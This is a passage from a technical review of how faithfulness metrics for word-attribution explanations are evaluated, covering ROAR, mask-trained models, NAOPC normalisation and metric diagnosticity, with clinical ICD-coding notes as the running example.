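$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \left[ b(r) - p(r) \right] dr}{\int_0^1 \left[ b(r) - b(1) \right] dr}$$

The score is based on the sum of the areas between the 10% steps. A score of 0% means the explanation orders words no better than random, and 100% means performance drops immediately to its level on fully masked text.

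Two of the eight datasets come from MIMIC-III notes. In one, the model predicts whether a patient has diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia is chronic or acute. The notes average more than 2,200 tokens. The table gives RACU in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs, for a recurrent network with attention and for RoBERTa.

| Method | Diabetes, recurrent | Diabetes, RoBERTa | Anaemia, recurrent | Anaemia, RoBERTa |
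|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 66.5 (53.5 to 73.0) | – | 7.6 (0.8 to 15.5) | – |
| Gradient | 57.4 (50.4 to 65.2) | 57.9 (38.1 to 72.3) | 1.0 (−3.1 to 3.8) | 18.2 (4.4 to 30.0) |
| Input times gradient | 33.7 (18.0 to 40.7) | 53.4 (24.1 to 76.6) | 0.8 (−2.7 to 3.5) | 8.8 (−14.0 to 31.5) |
| Integrated gradients | 11.4 (−3.6 to 19.8) | 26.1 (1.0 to 38.1) | 4.9 (3.1 to 7.6) | 12.5 (5.5 to 23.8) |

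The plain gradient does well on diabetes, but in the recurrent network it does no better than chance on anaemia, although the notes come from the same hospital. A good result on one diagnosis is therefore weak evidence about another. The diabetes result also depended on recursion, because plain ROAR did not show the gradient to be faithful on that diagnosis.

These figures are limited evidence about highlights. RoBERTa read only the first 512 tokens of each note, and for the recurrent network the first 10% step removed about 220 tokens, far more than any coder would see highlighted. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing one token at a time, up to ten. With integrated gradients and RoBERTa on diabetes, performance was 55% after ten single removals but 65% after about 51 tokens were removed in one step, so the coarse steps had evidently left important words in place.

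A more basic weakness is that retraining produces a different model. Suppose again that the hospital's classifier relies on the name of the Larkfield Clinic. A faithful method highlights "Larkfield", and the researcher removes that name from every note. The new model learns to use "metformin" and "HbA1c" instead and performs almost as well, so the faithful highlight gets a poor score. The score depends on how much information about diabetes remains in the damaged notes, which is a property of the dataset. Recursive ROAR would remove "metformin" next, but by then the highlights would explain the replacement model. Madsen and colleagues accept that their method evaluates a model architecture on a task and cannot evaluate a particular trained model.

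Retraining can also leak the correct label. Madsen and colleagues compute importance for that label, so in the notes of patients with diabetes they mask words that point to diabetes. If "metformin" then remains only in the notes of patients without the diagnosis, the retrained model can learn to treat the word as evidence against diabetes, and its performance can rise as more words are masked. Madsen and colleagues saw this mostly in artificial question-answering tasks. They argue that the leak can make an attribution method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

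Work outside text classification gives further reasons for caution. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to the blurriness of attribution maps. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) reports that Rong and colleagues found ROAR ranks attribution methods inconsistently depending on whether the most or the least relevant features are removed first. ROAR would also take a lot of computation for ICD coding, because each code has its own highlights and would need its own copy of the dataset with those words removed and its own series of retrained models.

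### Training the model to expect gaps

An alternative is to train the model once on texts with missing words and then test that same model. Hase and colleagues' version, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the removal rules almost disappeared.

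Many explanation scores got worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, LIME's comprehensiveness score fell from 52 to 36 on a scale where 100 is a complete loss of probability. Hase and colleagues conclude that the tests overrate explanations of ordinary models, because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes their confidence to an extreme. Alternatively, a model trained on damaged texts may learn to use several clues at once, so that removing some of them really does matter less.

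Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used a wider range of masking rates. They left half of each training batch intact and masked the other half, drawing a rate between 0% and 100% for each text. Across sixteen datasets, this did not lower performance on unmasked text, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. The datasets included the diabetes and anaemia notes used in the earlier Recursive ROAR study. RoBERTa scored 76% and 84% on them, close to the 76% and 86% in that study.

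They also checked whether the masked texts were still unfamiliar to the model. A statistical test called MaSF compares the network's activations on each text with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently, including when an attribution method chose which words to mask. A pass is limited evidence, since this kind of test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that an input is familiar.

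Methods that hide words did best on these models, which is unsurprising because the test also hides words. On the diabetes dataset, the methods that ignore whether a word counts for or against the answer reached a RACU of about 90%. Madsen and colleagues suggest that a few words determine the answer, so this dataset may be too easy a test to distinguish good methods from mediocre ones.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, object that random masking leaves open which words to hide and how many, and may hide critical ones. For ICD coding, this could mean teaching a model to predict a fracture from a note that no longer mentions one. Their models produce a set of important features along with each prediction. During training, a second pass keeps those features and replaces the rest, and training penalizes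 the model if its answer changes or if the set is large. This method chooses masks more purposefully, but it also ties the model to its own built-in explanation.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it meets two conditions. Its scores must predict how much the output will change, within a stated tolerance (agreement), and the model's training must have covered the kind of altered input that the test uses (validity). Under this definition, masking tests on an ordinary ICD classifier would not establish faithfulness, however much the probabilities fell. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, a language model trained with masked inputs from the start.

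This strict rule leaves a hospital with an existing classifier little choice but to train another. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) raise this problem in *ICE* when they discuss F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that fine-tunes a model on altered inputs before testing it. They argue that fine-tuning shows how faithful the explanations would be if the model understood such inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know about the model in use. The validity condition is easier to defend for a new system, because its developers can add masks to training and then deploy the same model they test.

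### Removing part of a word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, try to avoid the problem by never removing a whole word. They set some of the numbers in each token's vector to zero, at random, in proportion to the token's attribution score $a_i$:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each number in the vector $x_i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of keeping it. For soft sufficiency $q_i = a_i$, so important tokens stay mostly intact. For soft comprehensiveness $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so important tokens lose the most. If "T2DM" has a score of 0.40 and "chest pain" 0.05, soft comprehensiveness deletes about 40% of the first vector and 5% of the second. With $p(\varnothing)$ as the probability for a blank input, the scores are

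$$\text{soft comp.} = \frac{\max(0,\, p(x) - p(x'))}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{soft suff.} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\, p(x) - p(x'))}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}$$

Higher is better for both, and each uses its own altered text $x'$.

To evaluate the change, Zhao and Aletras compared real attributions with random ones for the same texts and counted how often each test gave the real one the better score. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9%. On abstracts of clinical trials, the closest of their four tasks to hospital notes, the soft version raised the rate for comprehensiveness from 31.5% to 62.8%.

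The improvement is large, but random guessing would score about 50%. Only soft comprehensiveness beats that on average, and only slightly. Ties may explain some of the low figures, because clipping can give both attributions a score of zero.

A half-empty vector is also an unusual input, although it resembles what dropout produces, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The scale of the scores may be a bigger problem for long notes. Attention weights add up to 1, so over 1,485 tokens they average less than 0.001, and soft comprehensiveness would barely change most of the note. Rescaling the weights would fix this, but the result would then depend on how they were rescaled.

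### Comparing methods under one rule

Many researchers accept that removing words creates strange inputs, and only compare attribution methods with each other on the same model with the same removal rule. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this and notes that results depend on the rule. If masking lowers every score by a similar amount, the ranking of the methods stays the same.

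The random baseline can reveal such a general shift. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained a model on Yelp business reviews and tested it on Yelp and on two sets of film reviews. For DeepLift, an attribution method that compares the network's activations with those for a blank input, comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp and 0.21 and 0.23 on the film reviews. Random scores also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's advantage stayed at 0.04, and its higher scores are not evidence that its explanations were more faithful on unfamiliar text.

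The reply fails when the disturbance affects the methods unequally. One method may pick section headings and punctuation while another picks drug names, and removing the headings could disrupt the encoder in a way that removing drug names or random words does not. A method that hides words with mask tokens also has an advantage in a test that uses mask tokens, since both rely on the model's odd responses to those tokens.

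Basu and Chakraborty found a case where the ranking of attention and gradient explanations reverses when words are replaced instead of deleted. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that pointed to a particular answer. They counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For a Llama 3.2 model on a sentence-reasoning task, attention beat 86.4% of the random sets under deletion, slightly more than the gradient's 83.7%. Under replacement, attention beat only 42.6%, while the gradient beat 83.4%.

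Training a model on inputs with missing words can also reverse the ranking of explanation methods. In SNLI experiments by Hase and colleagues, Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, had a sufficiency score of 11.9, compared with 20.0 for LIME (lower is better). After Counterfactual Training, LIME had the better score, 27.1 compared with 31.0 for Anchors.

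Such reversals are not typical. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset for which Basu and Chakraborty tested attention, changing the rule moved the result across their threshold for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both rules and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty. Deletion usually gave higher scores on short texts, but on long film reviews replacement gave higher scores for most models. Llama 3.2, for example, scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. A tester working with discharge summaries therefore cannot assume in advance that either rule is the more cautious choice.

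## Can faithfulness scores be compared between models?

A higher faithfulness score doesn't necessarily mean that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's. Edin and colleagues show in *Normalized AOPC* that the score depends on how a model combines its inputs as well as on how good the explanation is. Suppose a hospital choosing between two coding models runs the same attribution method on both, with the same notes and the same removal rule, and gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one and 0.90 for the other. It can't conclude from these scores that the second model's highlights are more faithful. *Normalized AOPC* lists eleven papers that compare models on such scores, and published comparisons of ICD coding models are open to the same objection.

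### Two perfect explanations, two scores

The argument starts with two tiny models. Each takes four features, which count as 1 when present and 0 when removed:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both models are linear and output 1.0 for the full input. A feature's true contribution is its weight, so we know the perfect attribution for each model. The table shows how far the output has fallen after each removal when features are removed in the order given by that attribution. Edin and colleagues average these drops over the four removals, excluding the zero for the full input.

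| Model and order of removal | One removed | Two | Three | Four | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, most important first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, most important first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| $f_1$, least important first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$, least important first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

The top two means are comprehensiveness scores and the bottom two are sufficiency scores. $f_2$ scores better on both, although neither explanation contains any error. This model gets 70% of its output from one feature, so removing that feature first causes most of the drop in output.

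A flawed explanation of $f_2$ can score higher than the perfect explanation of $f_1$. If an attribution method ranks $x_1$ second, although it has no influence on $f_2$, the falls for $f_2$ are 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0. The comprehensiveness is then 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the perfect explanation of $f_1$.

Counting removals until the decision flips has the same problem. With a threshold of 0.5, $f_2$ flips after one removal and $f_1$ after two. This is why Edin and colleagues suspect that flip counts share the weakness.

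One could argue that $f_2$ is the better model to explain, because a one-word highlight accounts for 70% of its output, compared with 40% for $f_1$. A busy coder might care more about that than about the accuracy of a long ranking. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable, but they want researchers to measure it separately, using entropy (here, how widely importance is spread over the features), so that it isn't mistaken for faithfulness.

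### Models that combine words

The other two toy models treat the features in pairs. One takes the larger value in each pair and the other takes the smaller:

$$f_3(x) = 0.7\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\max(x_3, x_4)$$

$$f_4(x) = 0.7\min(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\min(x_3, x_4)$$

The larger value is 1 if at least one of the two features is present, so $f_3$ is an OR model. For example, either of two mentions of hypertension may be enough for a label. The smaller value is 1 only if both features are present, so $f_4$ is an AND model, which fits a label that requires both "past medical history" and "prostate cancer".

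These models have no weights that give the true attribution, so Edin and colleagues checked all 24 possible orders to find the highest and lowest scores. The orders below produce those scores.

| Model and limit | Order of removal | Falls | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, highest | $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.600 |
| OR, lowest | $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| AND, highest | $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 |
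| AND, lowest | $x_3, x_4, x_1, x_2$ | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.650 |

Even the worst possible ranking for the AND model has a higher comprehensiveness (0.65) than the best possible ranking for the OR model (0.60). Sufficiency has the same limits, but lower is better, so every ranking for the OR model beats every ranking for the AND model. Comparing raw scores between these two models would therefore give no information about the explanations.

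### Rescaling the score

Edin and colleagues propose placing each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

The perfect attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. The flawed ranking for $f_2$ gets 0.82 for comprehensiveness, correctly scoring below the perfect ranking for $f_1$.

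The algorithm in Edin and colleagues' paper uses the formula above and is the version to implement. The equation in the paper's text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead of the lower one, which makes every result exactly 1 too low, with a range of −1 to 0, but doesn't change the rankings.

Normalised scores still need a random baseline. The average normalised score over all 24 orders is 0.50 in both linear models, 0.33 in the OR model and 0.67 in the AND model. A normalised comprehensiveness of 0.5 is therefore better than chance for the OR model and worse than chance for the AND model.

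A single explanation may also be unable to reach both ideal scores. In the OR model, any ranking with the best comprehensiveness (0.60) has a sufficiency of 0.40, while the best possible sufficiency is 0.325. Comprehensiveness improves when both members of a pair are removed early, whereas sufficiency improves when one member of each pair is kept. An explanation may therefore miss the ideal on one test because it does well on the other.

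### Finding the limits

The exact version of NAOPC tests every order in which features can be removed. Twelve features can be removed in about 479 million orders, though a program that stored the model's outputs would need to run the model only 4,096 times, once for each possible set of removed features. Neither approach is feasible for a whole clinical note.

The approximate version uses beam search, an idea Edin and colleagues took from Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). To find the upper limit, the program masks each token alone and keeps the $B$ tokens with the largest falls. It extends each of these with every remaining token, adds the new fall to a running total, and keeps the $B$ largest totals. It repeats this until every token is masked, then divides the largest total by the number of tokens. A second search keeps the smallest totals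 to find the lower limit.

With $B = 1$ this is a greedy search, which can return the wrong upper limit on the OR model. No single removal changes the output, so the first choice is a four-way tie. If the program picks $x_3$, its best next step is $x_4$, and it ends with an upper limit of 0.40 when the true value is 0.60. A beam of three avoids this error because at least one of the three orders it keeps must start with $x_1$ or $x_2$.

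When the search underestimates the upper limit, a good explanation can get a normalised score above 1, which reveals the error. Edin and colleagues choose $B$ by starting at 1 and doubling it until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. This stopping rule is sensible, but limits that have stopped changing may still be wrong.

### What normalisation changed

Edin and colleagues tested twelve publicly available language models and eight attribution methods on film and business reviews, news topics and sentence reasoning, but not on clinical notes. For 339 short Yelp reviews, they could calculate the limits of the faithfulness score exactly. The upper limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

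They then used the Kendall correlation to compare rankings on longer texts before and after normalisation. The correlation is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when they disagree on every pair.

| Dataset | Ranking models, comp. | Ranking models, suff. | Ranking methods, comp. | Ranking methods, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
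| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rankings of models changed more than the rankings of attribution methods, most of all for comprehensiveness on AG-News, a set of news articles. Edin and colleagues slightly overstate this pattern when they call it consistent across all the datasets. On SNLI, the sufficiency ranking of models didn't change at all, though only three models were ranked. For comprehensiveness on SST-2, the correlations for models and attribution methods are almost equal.

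For a single text and a single model, normalisation can't change which method ranks first, because it subtracts one fixed number from every method's score and divides the result by another. The small changes in the method rankings come from averaging over texts, since texts with a narrow range between their limits count for more after normalisation.

Edin and colleagues recommend normalising faithfulness scores unless the only aim is to rank attribution methods within one model. This applies even when comparing two copies of a model trained with different random seeds. By the same logic, a classifier's outputs for the diabetes and anaemia codes are different functions of the note, so their raw faithfulness scores aren't directly comparable.

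Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp, DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through every layer of a transformer, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model fits badly with the simplifying assumptions of attribution methods, such as independent features. Another possible explanation, based on the toy models, is that a random order also scores lower on the RoBERTa model.

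Normalisation mattered less for longer texts. Edin and colleagues suspect this is because many token removals have no effect, which pushes both the scores and their limits towards 0 and 1. Clinical notes are even longer. Stopping at 100 tokens, as the medical coding study did, keeps the scores from bunching near 0 and 1, but probably also preserves the differences between models that normalisation is meant to remove.

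### The cost on a clinical note

A beam search needs about $B \times N^2$ runs of the model for each limit, where $N$ is the number of tokens. For a 6,000-token note and a beam of 5, that is

$$5 \times 6{,}000^2 = 180 \text{ million}$$

runs per limit, for one code on one note. The algorithm as printed would need about half as many, because it never tries a token that it has already masked.

Edin and colleagues took about ten minutes on a 512-token text, using BERT on an A100 graphics processor. If the time grows with the square of the length, a 6,000-token note would take about 23 hours per code. Each run would also have to process twelve times as much text, which could raise the time to eleven days per code. A note with sixteen codes would then take between two weeks and six months. These estimates are rough, since the measured time rose only tenfold between 100 and 512 tokens, which is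 slower than quadratic growth.

A beam of 5 may also be too small. For a BERT model trained on AG-News, the limits settled only at a beam of 1,000, which would require 36 billion runs for the 6,000-token note. Text length can't explain the need for such a wide beam, because the AG-News texts were shorter than the Yelp reviews, with a median of 37 words compared with 52. Edin and colleagues speculate that some features show their effect only when removed together, as in the OR model. If so, notes that repeat a diagnosis may also need wide beams.

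The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so researchers can calculate them once and reuse them for every method they test. But each code needs its own search. One run of the model gives the probabilities of all the codes, but searches for different codes soon mask different tokens, so they can't share runs. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, notes the same problem for ordinary AOPC.

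If the score covers only the first 100 tokens, the search can stop there too, which reduces it to about 3 million runs per limit. Sufficiency would then need its own pair of searches, because adding 100 tokens to a blank note is no longer the reverse of removing 100 from a full one. Ranking sentences instead would take even fewer runs, about 450,000 per limit for a note with 300 sentences, but the result would apply to highlighted sentences, not highlighted words.

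### Cheaper corrections

Researchers have used several simpler corrections. The table shows the results of applying them to the perfect attributions of the two linear models, for which a fair correction should give equal scores.

| Correction to comprehensiveness | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.90 | None |
| Divide by the fall to an empty input | 0.75 | 0.90 | One |
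| Subtract the score of a random order | 0.125 | 0.275 | $N$ per random order |
| Subtract sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.55 | $N$ |
| NAOPC | 1 | 1 | About $BN^2$ per limit |

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) introduced dividing by the fall in the model's output when the input is emptied. The paper scored the same human-marked highlights on several models and found that sufficiency was worse for RoBERTa than for simpler models on five of six datasets. Because the highlights were the same for every model, the difference came from the models.

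Their correction helps when a model favours one answer even on an empty input. One of their classifiers predicted "no personal attack" for an empty comment, so highlighting nothing scored as perfectly sufficient before the correction. In ICD coding, the probability of most codes is likely to be near zero for an empty note, so the division would change little for a confidently predicted code. It changes nothing for the four toy models, which all fall from 1 to 0.

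*Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) similarly rescales by the end points of the curve and calls this "analogous in spirit" to NAOPC. This rescaling needs much less computation than NAOPC, but it corrects only for where the curve starts and ends.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) also used the empty-input correction when reporting that its training method made explanations more faithful. The training encourages a model to rely on high-scoring words and ignore the rest. That could turn a model like $f_1$ into one like $f_2$, which would improve its faithfulness scores even if the attributions were no more accurate.

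Reporting the score of a random order shows whether a method beats chance, which NAOPC alone doesn't, but it doesn't show the highest score possible for each model. Subtracting sufficiency has a similar effect. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) measures the gap between removing the least important tokens first and removing the most important first, and states that this gap should be near zero for random orders. A gap of zero then indicates chance performance for every model, but the largest possible gap is 0.55 for $f_2$, 0.25 for $f_1$ and 0.20 for the OR and AND models.

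The RACU score of Madsen and colleagues combines a random baseline with an assumed ceiling of 100%, set by performance on fully masked text. In later work on models trained with masks, they got scores well above this ceiling. Hiding one token at a time, and separating words that support the answer from words that oppose it, gave 193% on the diabetes notes and 165% on the anaemia notes. Masking only the supporting words can push a model towards the opposite answer, so that it performs worse than on fully masked text.

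A greedy search comes closer to the true maximum score. On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, Zhou and Shah reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717 with a greedy search (a beam of 1) and 0.740 with a beam of 100. LIME scored 0.682 and a random order 0.218. The greedy search took 0.38 seconds per sentence, less than a tenth of the time the wide beam took. However, a greedy search can miss words that matter only in combination, and on a 6,000-token note it would still need about 18 million model runs for each limit.

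Hase and colleagues gave each explanation a fixed budget, typically 1,000 model runs. Their search starts from ten random selections of words and keeps any change that improves the score. When Counterfactual Training lowered LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 52 to 36, the best score their search could find also fell, from 73 to 48. LIME reached 71% of the best known score before the change and 76% after it, so its explanations may not have become less faithful. This percentage also rose on three of the other four datasets in their main results, and fell on SNLI.

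On one of those datasets, LIME scored higher than the search, so the best score the search finds isn't always the highest possible. The limit of 1,000 runs would be a bigger problem for clinical notes, because masking the tokens of a 6,000-token note one at a time would take 6,000 runs.

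## What shows that a faithfulness test measures faithfulness?

Two faithfulness tests can rank the same explanation best and worst. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared four explanations of a classifier's output for one film-review sentence. On sufficiency, the explanation made by omitting each word in turn ranked first and LIME's ranked last. The two swapped places on a test that counts how many words must be removed before the classifier's decision flips.

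For a real model, researchers don't have the correct explanation to compare against, so they have asked whether different faithfulness tests measure the same thing, and have built artificial cases in which they know the correct explanation.

### Three explanations, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse a ranking given by either of the others. Their example has four features and a model whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. With only two features left, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. (Dividing everything by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking.)

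Infidelity here removes one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two features of each explanation.

| Explanation (scores for features 1 to 4) | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
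| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is zero. But it has the worst sufficiency, because the model's score is only 1 when features 1 and 2 are kept alone. Explanation C has the best comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which give that same low score.

The model is an ordinary one, since adding a feature never lowers its score. Feature 1 raises the score a lot when the other features are present and very little when they are absent. The word "acute" could behave this way in a note about acute kidney failure. Removing it might change the code the model assigns, but the word alone is little evidence for any code.

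### Three ways to read a highlight

Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight published tests and find three readings of what an explanation means. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation treat attribution scores as predictions of how the output will change. Comprehensiveness and AOPC check whether the output depends on the selected words. Sufficiency and the insertion curve check whether the selected words are enough to support the output. A highlight alone doesn't show which reading is meant, and it may be accurate on one reading and wrong on another.

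If that is right, the disagreement isn't measurement error, and averaging the tests wouldn't give a result closer to a true value. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use has to determine which reading applies. Their example is the letter that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which assign each factor a share of the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile.

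Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the pair, so if the lender's letter has room for two reasons, it lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the pair would remove the full 4. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

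Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by the effect of removing each one isn't a general solution either. If two factors are present and each is enough to trigger a penalty, removing only one has no effect, so neither gets credit.

The same reasoning helps with medical coding. A coder deciding whether to accept a code wants to know whether the highlighted words support it, which is closer to sufficiency. An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the Larkfield Clinic's name wants to know whether the output depends on that name, which is closer to comprehensiveness. But neither use determines how many words to remove or what to put in their place.

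The right kind of test may still not work. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues that found some of these measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

### Tests that resemble the methods they judge

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a perturbation test is itself an attribution method. When AOPC deletes a single token, it computes the same number as leave-one-out, an attribution method. A high score may then show only that the method being tested agrees with another attribution method.

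They tested this on film-review sentences with a BERT classifier and three attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn. Marg replaces a word with alternatives to which BERT assigns a high probability and averages the results. HEDGE divides the sentence into phrases and scores each phrase with padding in place of all the other words. The table shows the results of three tests, and higher values are better in each.

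| Method | AOPC, deleting top words | AOPC, replacing top words | Area under the curve, padding unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.984 |

Each method wins the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests to compare methods at all.

I think this objection goes too far, and the table gives some grounds for doubt. HEDGE came last on all four deletion and replacement tests, including the one its inventors had used. It came first only when the test removed the unimportant words instead of the important ones, which changes what the test measures, not just how it removes words. The reversal between leave-one-out and Marg is better evidence for the objection, although Marg's lead under replacement is only 0.013.

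Resemblance between a test and an attribution method can be appropriate. If someone wants to know how the prediction changes when a word is removed from a note, deleting the word is the obvious measurement, and a method that does the same thing deserves to rank first. But it is a mistake to treat that ranking as evidence of faithfulness in general.

Zhou and Shah take the objection further by pointing out that the winner of some tests is certain before anyone runs them. Occlusion (also called leave-one-out) always gets the best possible score on a test of how well attribution scores correlate with the effects of removing one feature at a time. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a beam search can search directly for the ranking with the best score. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would use LIME if that score really measures the quality of an explanation.

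One way to check a faithfulness test is to optimise explanations for it and see how they score on other tests, since Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah did this by searching for the explanations with the largest gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. When words were removed in the order these explanations ranked them, the model's decision flipped after 25.2% of the words were gone, compared with 28.1% for LIME and 72.3% for random scores. The explanations' correlation with the effects of removing single words was 0.438, below LIME's 0.527 but above SHAP's 0.369. They still had an advantage after random noise was added to the rankings, which suggests that the search had not merely found quirks in the model's responses.

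The results reduce the concern about overfitting to one formula, but they are weaker evidence about faithfulness because the other tests also remove words and measure the output. One of those tests, which checks whether the probability rises steadily as more important words go back into the text, was plainly defective. Random explanations got the best score on it, 0.599, while LIME got 0.342.

Another kind of test checks whether similar texts receive similar explanations, without removing any words. It can penalise a faithful explanation, as Ju and colleagues showed with a model designed to show which words it uses. One part of the model selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and another part classifies the sentence from those words alone. The researchers searched for versions of each sentence with about 10% of the words changed, a similar meaning and the same prediction. For 31.8%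 of the sentences, they found a version for which the model selected entirely different words, so a faithful explanation would also have changed completely. A coding model could likewise use different evidence after someone writes "HTN" for "hypertension", even if it assigns the same code.

### Real explanations against random ones

Chan and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate the tests themselves, which they call diagnosticity. It is the probability that a test $F$ gives the better score to explanation $u$ when $u$ really is more faithful than $v$:

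$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Since nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, one study paired explanations from LIME, word omission and gradient methods with random scores for the same text. It assumed that the real explanation was very likely the more faithful one. The study proves that its estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$ if the chance that this assumption is wrong is below $\varepsilon$.

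They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The table gives averages over two sets of film reviews and one of news articles.

| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
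| Share of words removed before the decision flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word flips the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The poor result in the last row mostly reflects ties. Removing one word rarely flips a decision, so the real and random explanations usually both score zero, and a tie counts against the test.

Comprehensiveness does best on average, but in almost a quarter of the pairs it did not rank the real explanation above a random one. Averaging over many notes reduces the effect of such errors when comparing attribution methods, but it doesn't help a coder judge whether a particular highlight is trustworthy.

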